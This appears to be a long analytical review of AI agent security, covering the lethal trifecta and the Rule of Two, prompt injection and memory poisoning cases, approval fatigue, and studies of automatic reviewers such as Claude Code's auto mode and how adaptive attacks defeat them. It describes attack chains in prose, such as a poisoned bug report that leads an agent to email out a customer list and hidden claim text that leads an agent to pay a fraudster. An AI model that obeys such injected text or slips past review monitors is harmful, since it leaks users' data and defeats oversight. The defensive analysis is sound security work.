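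An agent can do more with a credential limited to one task than with no access to private data. Invariant Labs' attack on GitHub's MCP server relied on a connection to the user's whole account, and Parkinson and colleagues point out that a token that could read only one repository would have prevented it. But the user's next task might be to fix a failing build, which requires write permission, and the one after that might involve another repository. Someone has to issue a new credential each time the needs change, so a broad one is more convenient. Parkinson and colleagues cite an analysis of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows, 99.8 percent of which had more permissions than they needed. Agents don't reliably choose the narrower option either. In a test with 544 scenarios, 6 of 11 agents used a more powerful tool than necessary in over 30 percent of cases.

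GitHub can issue apps tokens that expire after an hour and work only on named repositories. Limiting the repositories probably does more to prevent a leak than the expiry does, because an agent can read a file in seconds and the text stays in its context window after the token expires.

Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues (2026), in *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture*, describe a case from late 2026 in which a defence contractor connected a personal coding agent with administrative credentials to an unclassified Pentagon network. Over two months, the agent sent passwords and a map of the network to an outside website. A credential limited to one task would have given the agent far less to send, whether or not an attacker was involved.

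Willison advises giving coding agents only test accounts with strict spending limits, which reduce the damage if the keys are stolen, as they may be. With a $50 limit, the owner of a stolen key loses about $50 and some time. The limit doesn't protect data, however, including any real customer records a team copies into the test account to make its tests realistic. This arrangement works well for writing and testing new code, but usually not for investigating a fault that appears only with real customers.

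A developer can also keep the keys out of the context window. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) lists "don't trust agents with secrets" among the principles behind its automated workflows. For example, a separate program can add the key to each request after the agent sends the request. The agent can't reveal the key, but an attacker who injects instructions can still use whatever access the program provides.

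In August 2026, Willison wrote in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* that he wanted to put more effort into finding a productive way to run agents without any data or tools that could cause harm. His reason was that the latest models had proved very good at getting through firewalls when their instructions appeared to come from a credible source.

### Deciding whose text to trust

A filter on untrusted content needs some way to tell whose text is safe. For email, this is usually the sender, and for code it is the author. GitHub has built an author filter for its automated workflows. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes five levels of trust:

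| Level | What qualifies |
|---|---|
| Merged | Changes that a maintainer has accepted into the main code |
| Approved | Content from owners, members and collaborators, and everything in private repositories |
| Unapproved | Content from other contributors, including first-time ones |
| None | Content from anonymous users and new users with no history |
| Blocked | Content from users whom the maintainers have blocked |

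The developer sets a minimum level, and a gateway removes everything below it before the model sees it. The gateway also logs what it removed, so someone can check whether the filter is hiding useful material.

The default minimum for public repositories is "approved", which hides most bug reports from strangers. GitHub's *Example*, a guide to automated repository maintenance, lowers the minimum to "unapproved" so that the assistant can read issues from outside contributors. Without those issues, it would have few bug reports to handle. When someone proposed a similar filter for GitHub's MCP server in 2025, DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* called it "interesting but crude" for the same reason.

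The top level of trust depends on what maintainers check. A stranger's change becomes fully trusted once a maintainer merges it, even if the maintainer checked that the code works but didn't check the comments for instructions to an agent.

Treating everything in a private repository as approved is riskier. It makes sense if only staff write there, but companies often connect their private systems to public ones. In the attack on Cursor that Zenity Labs demonstrated, the hostile ticket was in Jira, an internal project tracker, but its text had arrived as an email to Zendesk, the support software connected to Jira.

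Cursor advises users to connect only servers that read trusted content, but users may not be able to tell which ones do. The Jira server is the same program whether or not the company has connected Zendesk to Jira, so a user who correctly approved it in January could be exposed in March because a colleague in customer support changed a setting.

Willison's definition is safer because it depends only on whether an attacker could have written the text. By that definition, a customer database is untrusted if it contains anything people typed into a web form, such as a name or a delivery note. The developer may still be able to use part of it. A date or a price stored as a number can't contain a sentence, so an agent that reads only such columns gets no instructions from strangers.

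An inbox is harder to divide, because one message can be both untrusted and private. A message from a new patient to a doctor could come from anyone, but its contents may be confidential. An assistant that reads it has both [A] and [B], and filtering by sender can't separate them. The doctor can either keep such messages from the assistant or prevent it from sending anything without supervision.

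### What an agent can drop partway through

Meta sometimes allows an agent to swap one property for another during a session. Whether the swap is safe depends on what is already in the context window.

If an agent loses access to its web tool after reading a hostile page, the page's text is still in its context window, so [A] applies until a new session starts. Private data also stays in the context window until then. In a simulated example by Parkinson and colleagues, a hijacked agent gets access to eight private repositories, and the program that issues its permissions later withdraws that access. About fifteen minutes afterwards, the agent asks to publish a change in a public repository. The program denies the request because the agent may still have the private code in its context window.

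[B] also covers sensitive systems, and an agent can lose this kind of access faster. If the agent could alter a production server but never read anything private from it, revoking its login removes the danger at once. The service itself must reject the login, because it isn't enough for the developer to stop supplying the password.

[C] depends on tools that ordinary code controls. When the harness stops running the sending tool, nothing in the context window can make it run. An agent that has [C] and one other property can therefore always gain the third within the same session by giving up [C]. Giving up [B] works only if the agent has read no private data, and giving up [A] doesn't work once it has read a stranger's text:

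| Starts with | Gives up | Gains | Does this obey the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| [AC] | [C] | [B] | Yes, because hostile text can reach private data but the agent can't act on it |
| [BC] | [C] | [A] | Yes, for the same reason |
| [AC] | [A] | [B] | No, because the hostile text is still in the window |
| [BC] | [B] | [A] | No, if the agent has read private data |
| [AB] | [A] | [C] | No, because the hostile text is still in the window |
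| [AB] | [B] | [C] | No, if the agent has read private data |

The two exchanges that always work both end in [AB]. An agent that has read strangers' text and private data can't leave [AB] without a fresh context window, which is why Meta uses the term "one-way switch" for its example of an agent moving from internet research to internal systems.

*Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) describes a task that suits this switch. A company asks an agent to look up a newly reported security flaw online and check whether its AI training pipeline uses the affected software. The agent may also be able to read the company's model weights, the files that make up its AI models, so an open internet connection would give it a way to leak them. The paper proposes forbidding agents that access model weights from using the internet. With Meta's switch, the agent can read about the flaw,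 lose its connection and then examine the pipeline.

To make the switch safely, the harness must close every outbound channel, including images in the agent's answer, before it opens the private system. It must also stop any process the agent started earlier, since a script left running from the internet phase could send out whatever later appears in the agent's folder.

The agent also can't install the corrected software, because [C] includes state changes. It can only tell an engineer what it found, and text on a hostile page might have caused it to report that everything is fine.

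### Passing work to a fresh session

A fresh session could install the correction if it needed no untrusted text, but it has to learn what to install, and the obvious source is the first session's report. The model wrote that report after reading a hostile page, so the report may contain the attacker's instructions in the model's own words. A fresh session that starts with the report is therefore processing untrusted input again ([A]).

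Parkinson and colleagues make the same point about moving private code into a public repository. Starting a new session isn't enough if that session acquires the same properties. The owner must either approve an exception or use a trusted process that removes the dangerous material before handing over the rest.

One such process limits the handover to a few fixed answers. In *L3M* (2026), an agent that sorts bug reports never reads them. An ordinary program gives each report to a separate model, which has no files or network access, to check whether the report describes a fault in one part of the software. The program accepts only one of three words as the answer and passes it to the agent. A hostile report can take over that model but can only change which word it returns, so the attacker has at most log<sub>2</sub>(3), or about 1.6, bits of influence per report.

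An attacker who controls only a one-word answer can hide a real fault or invent a false one, but can't tell the sorting agent to email a password. This protection is lost if the sorting agent also opens the report, perhaps because one word didn't give it enough information. Fixed answers suit sorting and yes-or-no checks, but not a task such as drafting a reply to a complaint, where the next session needs to know what the customer said.

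Some products make it easy to resume an old session by accident. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) notes that many interfaces make the button for resuming the last session more prominent than the one for starting a new session. Resuming restores any untrusted content from the old session, usually without review.

### Two agents that obey the rule and together break it

Suppose a software company runs two agents. The intake agent reads bug reports that anyone can submit and writes a summary of each to a shared folder. It has [A] and [C], but it can't open anything private. The notices agent looks up which customers a fault affects and emails them when engineers have fixed it. It has [B] and [C]. Its developer decides that it lacks [A] because it reads only the shared folder and the customer database, which contains nothing that customers typed.

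1. An attacker submits a bug report containing instructions for any agent that deals with customers.
2. The intake agent includes those instructions in its summary. It has nothing private to leak, and an engineer who checks its log sees that it read a report and saved a file.
3. The next morning, the notices agent starts with an empty context window and opens the summary. It follows the instructions, collects the customer list and emails it to the attacker.

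The notices agent's developer mistakenly treated the folder as trusted. Once the intake agent can write there, anyone on the internet can add text to it, so the notices agent has all three properties. Restricting its emails to addresses in the customer database wouldn't be enough, because the attacker may be a customer. The company could instead have the intake agent fill in two fixed fields, one for the affected part of the product and one for severity, and have ordinary code reject anything else.

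Private data can also travel this way. An agent with [A] and [B] might save its working notes to a folder that a web research agent with [A] and [C] later reads. The first agent already has [C], because saving a file is a state change, but a developer who thinks of state changes as payments and deletions probably won't notice.

Reviewing one agent at a time would reveal neither leak. Automatic checks can miss such leaks too. *Bounded Agents* (2026) proposes keeping a record of each session's actions that the model can't alter, so that software can block forbidden combinations. But the record covers only one session, and in the example the hostile text arrives in one session and causes harm in another.

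A company could treat every session that reads untrusted text as contaminated and restrict its later actions. Hegelich and colleagues tested a yes-or-no rule of this kind on 12 harmless coding workflows, and it rejected 10 of them. The test was small, and the team designed it to show the advantages of its own system, which records where each shared file came from. Still, a high rejection rate isn't surprising, because much ordinary programming starts with somebody else's bug report.

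### Memory as a fourth property

An agent with lasting memory can pass text to its later sessions. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) observes that agents load their own earlier notes as instructions, and that nothing checks a note when the agent creates it.

*Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) includes 20 test tasks in which a user asks an agent to process an ordinary email or document. The text contains a few lines that look like settings, and the agent saves them in a summary for later. In 10 other tasks, an add-on writes directly to the memory file, and the agent treats the addition as its own writing when it next starts. Memory can also carry private data. In a test case in *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), an agent saves a confidential revenue forecast on the first day and retrieves it on the fourth while drafting a different report.

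In January 2026 the security company Palo Alto Networks proposed adding persistent memory to the lethal trifecta as a fourth capability, in *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis*. OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that runs on the user's computer and can work through messaging apps such as WhatsApp. It stored text from web pages, the user's commands and the output of add-ons in the same way, with no record of how far to trust each and no expiry date. An attacker could therefore plant an instruction in a forwarded message and have it take effect a week later, or split the instruction into several harmless-looking pieces for the agent to put together later. An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine similarly argued that earlier agents already had the trifecta and that OpenClaw added memory.

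Palo Alto Networks described scenarios, but Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated a simple version in *Taming OpenClaw*. They planted a false rule in OpenClaw's memory, and the assistant then refused harmless requests in later sessions, though nobody lost any data. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a more destructive possibility, in which agents with few permissions pass a planted instruction through shared memory to agents that can delete a company's files and backups. According to the paper, nobody has publicly observed the whole sequence, and deleting the original email wouldn't remove the copies in memory.

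Memory doesn't belong on Willison's list because removing it doesn't prevent the theft, whereas removing any one of his three properties does. The email assistant in the earlier example leaked the user's messages within one session, so a rule that allowed any three of the four properties would permit that assistant as long as it kept no memory between sessions. Palo Alto Networks itself calls memory an "accelerant", which is closer to its role.

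Developers can account for memory without adding a fourth property. A session has [A] if it loads notes that an earlier session saved after reading strangers' text, and it has [B] if the notes contain private facts. An assistant that reads its user's mail and keeps everything in one memory may therefore start each new session with both properties. Under Meta's rule, it would then need supervision whenever it acted or communicated.

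A developer can avoid this by making the memory read-only once a session has opened anything from a stranger. The assistant could not save anything from incoming mail after that, including the date of a meeting a client proposed. *Agentic AI Containment Architecture for Security Hardening* (2026) suggests a less strict arrangement, in which the agent discards its working memory after each run and a separate checker screens anything it wants to keep. The assistant could then remember the meeting, but if the checker is another language model, a well-disguised instruction might get past it too.

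People can also inspect the files themselves. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that the security company Snyk recommends that users do this after they install add-ons from untrusted sources, because an agent has no way to tell which entries its user wrote and which an add-on inserted. Users can often tell the difference, at least while the file is short enough to read.

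## When a task needs all three: human approval, automatic review and resistant models

The main practical objection to both rules is that the agents people want most need all three properties. Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a bug a customer reported. The agent has to read the customer's report and other people's software, which gives it [A]. It needs the company's private code, which gives it [B], and it has to run commands and save changes, which gives it [C]. If the agent lacked any one of these, the programmer would have to do much of the work.

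In a 2025 talk, Willison said he gets enormous value from coding agents that run with as few restrictions as possible, but is deeply concerned about the risks. Because such agents are useful, many people will run them whatever the rules are, though their usefulness doesn't show that they are safe. OpenAI's guide for companies, *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), warns that controls that make legitimate work difficult can push users towards less governed tools.

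Meta's rule allows an agent to combine all three properties if it is supervised, either by a person or by "another reliable means of validation". A model that resisted attacks well enough would make the rule unnecessary. By the end of 2026, researchers had tested how well people and software supervise agents, and how well models resist attacks on their own.

### What an approval has to show

Suppose an email assistant is about to send a message, and its app prompts the user to allow or refuse "Send email". The user can't tell whether the assistant is confirming lunch or forwarding a password reset. To judge the request, the user needs to see the recipient's address, the full text and any attachments. OpenAI advises companies to show reviewers the proposed effect, the resource it affects and the destination, not just the name of a familiar service.

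Even an accurate description of an action can leave out what the action commits the user to. OpenAI's guide describes an agent that processes invoices and notices that a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse. The company allows payments to that vendor, and the amount is within the agent's limit, so an approval request showing only those two facts would look routine. But renewing the subscription means signing a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do.

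Coding agents usually ask for approval by showing a command, which can be even harder to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents harming users' files and finds that the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 reports, the approval request showed the command but not what it would do to the files. A short command can start a script that contains any code, and a user who approves the command approves the whole script without seeing it. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking, since the alternative was to answer hundreds of requests per session.

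The approval request must also arrive before the action has any effect. Notion's warning about an outside address came too late. Refusing one action doesn't prevent data from leaking another way. If an assistant has read confidential records to draft a message and the user rejects the draft, the assistant could still leak the records through any tool that runs without approval.

### Why people approve without looking

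A Hacker News commenter objected to Meta's rule because hurried approval gives the agent back its third property. If the user of an email assistant clicks "allow" every time, the assistant will send out a stolen message just as it would have without asking.

Users slip into this habit partly because, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out, the person overseeing an agent is usually also trying to get something done with it. Each request interrupts that work, and approving it is the quickest way to continue. After many routine requests, users stop paying close attention, which researchers call approval fatigue.

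*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 64 percent said they often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. Developers were most likely to do this for actions that used the internet, outside services or connected tools (36 percent), and least likely for actions that read secrets or other sensitive files (21 percent). They therefore seem to check access to private data more carefully than access to the channels through which it could leave.

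Of the developers who closely reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61 percent often approved some kind of action without close review. The figure for other developers was 67 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful either. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 percent often approved actions without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who had not. This gap remained after the team adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which mattered because heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more actions.

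Developers who inspected diffs, which show what changed in a file, were less likely to approve without careful review four kinds of action, including reading secrets and running destructive commands. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check.

The survey relied on developers' self-reports, and the team didn't try to recruit a representative sample. Quick approval can also be reasonable, since most of a coding agent's actions are harmless. But a user who has stopped reading the requests will approve the rare harmful action too.

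Asking a person to approve more actions may make this worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires with each request and finds that a system can become less safe by asking more often. This result comes from a model rather than a study of people, so whether it holds in practice depends on how fast real reviewers tire.

### Anthropic's test of human and automatic review

In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. The user no longer approves each action. Instead, a classifier model checks every tool call and tries to block those that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. When it blocks a call, Claude looks for a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval.

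Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) justifies the change with a study of 1,053 paid testers. An outside research vendor recruited the testers, who believed the study was about coding and worked with the agent in a purpose-built environment. In each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

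Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused the command. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 percent. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, from which the remaining numbers follow:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either a tester or auto mode could have stopped a command, together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6 percent, about half a percentage point more than auto mode alone. The testers refused only 5 percent of the commands that auto mode missed, compared with 15 percent of those it blocked. A tired human is therefore a poor backup for the software, because the two tend to miss the same commands.

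Testers also refused a smaller share of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. The drop is consistent with fatigue, though some of it may come from differences between testers, because those who click quickly get through more requests and may have been careless from the start.

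The testers had less reason to be careful than a programmer at work, because they had no projects or passwords of their own to lose. They also probably knew the test environment less well than a programmer knows their own code. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful. A programmer guarding a live customer database would probably catch more than 13.6 percent of dangerous commands, but would have to catch more than six times as many as the testers did to match auto mode.

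Anthropic's figures on real use are harder to interpret. Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission requests, but this could mean that nearly all the requests are safe. When Claude presents a plan for a whole task, users reject it 39 percent of the time. They often do so because they want something done differently, not because the plan is dangerous, but the rejections do show that people read plans. Reviewing one plan may be a better use of a person's attention than reviewing fifty commands, although a plan written before the agent opens a hostile file can't show what the file will make it do.

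The 89 percent figure depends on which commands the vendor inserted, and Anthropic's announcement doesn't list them. It also gives no overall rate at which auto mode blocks harmless actions. That rate matters because a reviewer that blocked everything would score 100 percent. At the software company Gusto, about 10 percent of sessions included at least one block, so auto mode lets most work continue.

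Anthropic sells Claude Code, designed the automatic reviewer and published the study to support a decision about its own product. That is a reason for someone else to repeat it, particularly with programmers working on their own projects. But Anthropic made good choices in using an outside vendor, hiding the study's purpose from the testers and giving auto mode the same commands. The gap is also too large for ordinary sampling error to explain.

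A comparison of real sessions supports the same conclusion but is weaker evidence. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with auto mode. A model graded the harm. Users chose the mode, and those working on risky systems might have preferred to approve each action, which would make manual approval look worse than it is.

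### Whether software is a reliable supervisor

Meta hoped that other AI systems would eventually be able to supervise agents, and auto mode is an attempt at this. Anthropic's evidence suggests that it supervises them better than a person who has to answer every request. But Meta asks for a reliable means of validation, which is a higher standard than outperforming a tired user.

Anthropic tested auto mode with Apollo Research, an AI safety company that inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. Apollo shared some of the attacks that had succeeded, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the systems it was protecting. The share of attacks it missed then fell from 12 to 7 percent. That figure includes the attacks Anthropic had seen, but auto mode also caught about half of the previously missed attacks in a set Apollo had withheld.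 Anthropic cautions that 7 percent is not the miss rate for ordinary use, because Apollo designed its attacks to find weaknesses.

Some of the improvements address leaks described earlier. Before Claude sends code to a repository, auto mode now checks whether the repository is public, private or trusted. A reviewer would have needed this information to stop the leak through GitHub's MCP server. Anthropic also put data theft in a category that the classifier is supposed never to approve, whatever the user wants. But the classifier still has to recognise the theft, and it might miss an upload disguised as a routine backup.

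OpenAI separates enforced controls, such as a block on unapproved destinations or a payment limit, from advisory checks, such as a model that reviews actions. It says advisory checks should never be the only protection against something that must not happen automatically. This advice also applies to the reviewer OpenAI offers in Codex. By this standard, an email assistant with all three properties could use a model to review ordinary replies, but an enforced control should prevent it from forwarding password resets to strangers.

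### None of 720 attempts

Anthropic's strongest evidence that the heuristics may no longer be necessary comes from a different test, in which it hired Trajectory Labs to attack coding agents with 72 prompt injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as data theft or financial fraud. Trajectory Labs ran each scenario ten times, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

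The attempts succeeded 5.83 percent of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol running in Codex with its automatic reviewer, and 19.03 percent of the time without the reviewer. The reviewer therefore stopped about 70 percent of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded. OpenAI released a new version of the reviewer shortly before Anthropic published these results, and the figures don't cover it.

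The Claude models were almost as resistant without auto mode. With the checks switched off, an average of 0.09 percent of attack attempts succeeded, or about two in 2,160 if the average covers the same three models. This is good evidence that the models resist these attacks, but only weak evidence of how much the automatic reviewer adds, because it had almost nothing left to block.

Zero successes also doesn't mean that the chance of success is zero. The usual 95 percent upper bound is the value of p, the success rate per attempt, at which n independent attempts would all fail 5 percent of the time:

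p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>

For 720 attempts, the bound is about 0.4 percent. But ten runs of the same scenario are not really independent, because an attack that fails once will probably fail again. If only the 72 scenarios count as independent, the bound rises to about 4 percent. The true rate could be far lower than either figure, but an attacker who can keep trying would have an even chance of succeeding within about 170 attempts at 0.4 percent, or about 17 at 4 percent.

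Both bounds apply only to attacks like those in the test. Trajectory Labs tuned its attacks on Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, and then used them on the newer ones. The results show that attacks that worked on the old model don't carry over to its successors, but not how the new models would fare against someone who kept adjusting an attack until it worked on them. Opus 5 did sometimes fail against repeated attempts in the figures Schneier quotes.

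### Attacks that adapt to the defence

A defence that stops every attack in a fixed set can still fail badly when the attacker adapts. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaking. Most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. When the team adapted its attacks to each defence, most of the 12 failed more than 90 percent of the time. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

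The automated tests on agents used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, and MetaSecAlign, a version of that Llama model trained to resist injections. The table shows results for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 Mini. "Fixed" is the success rate of one standard attack, and "adapted" is the share of scenarios in which at least one of up to 800 attempts succeeded.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adapted | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, adapted |
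|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Marking which text to trust (Spotlighting) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Repeating the user's request | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Injection detector (PIGuard) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| Injection detector (Model Armor) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| Comparing two runs of the agent (MELON) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The first row is the most relevant to Anthropic's claim. With no added defence, GPT-5 Mini resisted the fixed attack every time, so a test using only that attack would have made it look immune. Yet adapted attacks succeeded in three quarters of the scenarios. Training a model specifically to resist injections didn't solve the problem either. MetaSecAlign's originally reported attack success rate was 2 percent, but Nasr and colleagues reached 96 percent.

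PIGuard held up best with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74 percent with no defence to 39 percent. Someone who avoids the Rule of Two because it reduces an agent's usefulness too much may find that a strong filter also reduces it a lot.

More than 500 people also took part in a contest with $20,000 in prizes. The contest added other models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and xAI's Grok 4, and contestants beat every challenge. On one travel task, the success rate against GPT-5 rounds to zero, but so many people tried that somebody still succeeded.

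The published results include no Claude model, and all the models are older than those Trajectory Labs tested, so the study doesn't refute Anthropic's figures. But it shows why 720 attempts with attacks tuned on a different model can't settle the matter. Nicholas Carlini, a lead author of the study, also contributed to Anthropic's announcement.

Anthropic's defenders could reply that the attackers in the study had unusual advantages. They could make hundreds of attempts and see how the agent responded, whereas someone who sends a hostile email may never learn whether it worked. Attempts on that scale might also alert the company that runs the model. These obstacles are real when the target is a private system whose tools and settings the attacker doesn't know, but they matter less for Claude Code, because anyone can buy it, practise on their own computer and then use only the attack that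 worked.

### What outsiders found

Willison read the two 2025 papers together when they appeared. He doubted that reliable defences would come soon and called Meta's rule the best practical advice until they did. Anthropic's announcement therefore directly challenged his position, and Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic joked that the company should have called it "defeating the lethal trifecta".

Replying in August 2026, Willison agreed that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but pointed out that it would still have let through 11 percent of the dangerous commands. He worried more about prompt injection than about accidents, and wanted more independent confirmation before believing that Anthropic had solved it. He gave the example of a hostile software package whose instructions include an ordinary-looking step that starts a second malicious program. Programmers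 run such steps all the time, and he wasn't sure how any version of auto mode could protect against this one.

Less than three weeks later, Johann Rehberger published an attack in which Claude Code, using Opus 5 in auto mode, ran an attacker's program after being asked to summarise a web page. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that the main version worked in three of five runs, and that another version worked in three of five runs in one configuration and four of five in another. Three successes in five are consistent with a true rate from about 15 to 95 percent, so the "up to 80 percent" in press reports is very uncertain. But even the low end of that range is far above the bounds calculated from Trajectory Labs' test.

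According to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*, Anthropic told Rehberger that the behaviour was working as designed. In a few runs, Claude noticed something was wrong and tried to stop the program, but auto mode blocked the command. A reviewer that judges each action separately can make this mistake, because stopping a running program often looks destructive.

Willison (2026) first presented the attack as a prompt injection, then corrected this after a reader objected. Claude never followed malicious instructions from the web page. It took steps that seemed sensible, but the attacker had set up the environment to make them harmful. Rehberger's result is therefore consistent with the claim that Opus 5 resists injected instructions, but it shows that an attacker may not need them. Even a model that never followed injected instructions could still run an attacker's program.

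AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* is more directly relevant to the claim about injections. The research institute used prompt injection to make Claude Code, in auto mode, run an attacker's code when a user asked it to check a software library for security problems. The attack worked on Sonnet 5, one of the three models that resisted all of Trajectory Labs' attempts, and a similar attack worked on Codex with GPT-5.5 and its automatic reviewer. The tests may have used different versions of auto mode, and one working exploit can't establish how often attacks succeed, but it does show that Sonnet 5 wasn't immune despite resisting 72 scenarios.

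Resistant models make an attack much less likely to work, but they don't yet meet Meta's condition for dropping the rule. How much this matters depends on what the agent can access. A programmer working on a hobby project with no valuable passwords on the computer can reasonably rely on auto mode, because a rare failure would do little damage. A company whose agent can read every customer's records needs the limits to work even when the model fails.

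Rehberger recommends running unattended coding agents in a container or virtual machine, restricting their network access, and keeping personal files and login keys out of reach, and Willison agrees. These measures would limit the damage from both Rehberger's attack and an ordinary injection, because they don't depend on how the attacker misled the agent. Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode doesn't eliminate risk, and still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves before high-stakes changes to production systems. A person checking one such change is likely to do better than the testers did after fifty requests.

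In October 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most Claude apps on its individual and team plans. The safety figures it had published covered only Claude Code. An assistant that handles a user's mail and files faces different attacks, and its user may not be able to use a test account or a container instead.

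## Harms that the heuristics do not count

Security engineers traditionally protect confidentiality (keeping information from people who have no right to it), integrity (keeping data and systems correct), and availability (keeping them usable). A system can have one of these without the others. Schneier on Security's *AI Agents Need Data Integrity* (2025) notes that a system that is always running but spreads misinformation only amplifies risk.

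The lethal trifecta covers confidentiality. Meta's rule adds some attacks on integrity, and neither was built around availability. The security company Blue41 illustrates the limits of these heuristics with an insurer whose agent reads claim documents and can pay claims. A fraudster hides instructions in a claim, and the agent sends €4,800 to the fraudster's account. Blue41 argues that this agent lacks the trifecta because no confidential data leaked. That is debatable, since a payment with a free-text reference could carry data out. But even if the insurer removed tools until the agent clearly satisfied both heuristics, the agent could still make the fraudulent payment.

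### False records

Suppose the agent can't pay anyone. It reads claim documents, looks up earlier claims and marks each new claim in the company's database as verified or doubtful. Ordinary software pays the verified claims overnight, using the account details on file. No outsider can read the database or the agent's log. Hidden text in a claim leads the agent to mark it as verified, and the insurer loses €4,800 when the software pays it.

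Like the online shop's agent that corrected stock records, the insurer's agent has all three of Meta's properties but no outbound channel, so it passes Willison's test but fails Meta's rule. The insurer would have to supervise the agent or remove one of the three properties.

Meta's rule covers such damage only if the developer recognises the altered system as sensitive. The dispute over [AC] agents raised the same problem. The rule also does not repair false records. Schneier on Security counts both the undo button and checksums (short codes that reveal whether data has changed) as integrity features. If the insurer keeps a history of every change and holds payments for a day, its staff can reverse a false entry, whatever caused it, if they notice it in time.

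### Exhausted budgets and services

To comply with Meta's rule, the insurer removes the agent's power to change records. The agent now reads claims, looks up earlier ones and shows an employee its recommendation. Blue41 describes how hidden text could still make the agent look up every earlier claim, one at a time, and retry any lookup that fails. The lookup service charges for each request and limits how many a customer can make. The bill rises, the service locks the insurer out, and genuine claims have to wait.

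The agent has [A] and [B] but changes nothing and sends nothing to the attacker, so it passes both tests. On a strict reading, requests to an outside lookup service might count as external communication. But the usual control on that property is an allowlist, and one containing only the lookup service wouldn't limit the number of requests.

An attacker can run up costs even when the agent has no private data at all. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, studied malicious tools that return long but plausible results and encourage the agent to call them again. Companies that provide models charge by the token, and each step usually sends the model the earlier results again. If the starting prompt has P tokens and each result adds T, then N calls to the model process

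N × P + (N(N − 1) / 2) × T

input tokens. With a prompt of 1,000 tokens and results of 2,000, ten calls process 100,000 tokens and twenty process 400,000. Doubling the number of calls thus quadruples the total.

Across 243 runs with six families of models, the most expensive attack cost $3.40 at list prices, while the most expensive harmless session cost $0.025. A company that ran 1,000 sessions a day would pay $3,400 if every session were attacked at that cost, instead of at most $25. The user may not notice such an attack. The malicious tool server in *Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) raised the cost of a query by up to 658 times and still delivered the correct result.

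A spending limit, the obvious protection, can also stop legitimate work. When Zhang and colleagues capped each session at $0.10, the agent completed 13 of 24 tasks. It completed 22 when the software released more money as the agent made progress. Deleting old tool results also saves money, but the agent then completed only 2 of 12 tasks that depended on earlier results. When the results were compressed instead, it completed 10 or 11, depending on the provider.

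### False answers

Even if the insurer also limits the number of lookups, the agent can still recommend that the employee pay the fraudulent claim and say that all the documents are in order. If the employee believes the agent, the insurer loses the same €4,800.

The agent again has only [A] and [B], so it passes both tests. Meta lists misinformation in an agent's answer among the "lower consequence outcomes" that its rule doesn't address. But the consequence depends on what the reader does with the answer. Here, giving up [C] has only moved the last step of the attack from the agent to an employee. In a similar example from Sotiropoulos (2026), *Agentic Security*, an attacker corrupts the memory that a Copilot assistant uses to check a supplier payment against company policy. The assistant reports that the fraudulent payment meets the policy, and a finance employee approves it.

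| The insurer's agent | Lethal trifecta test | Agents Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| Marks a false claim as verified | Passes | Fails |
| Makes endless paid lookups | Passes | Passes |
| Recommends paying a false claim | Passes | Passes |

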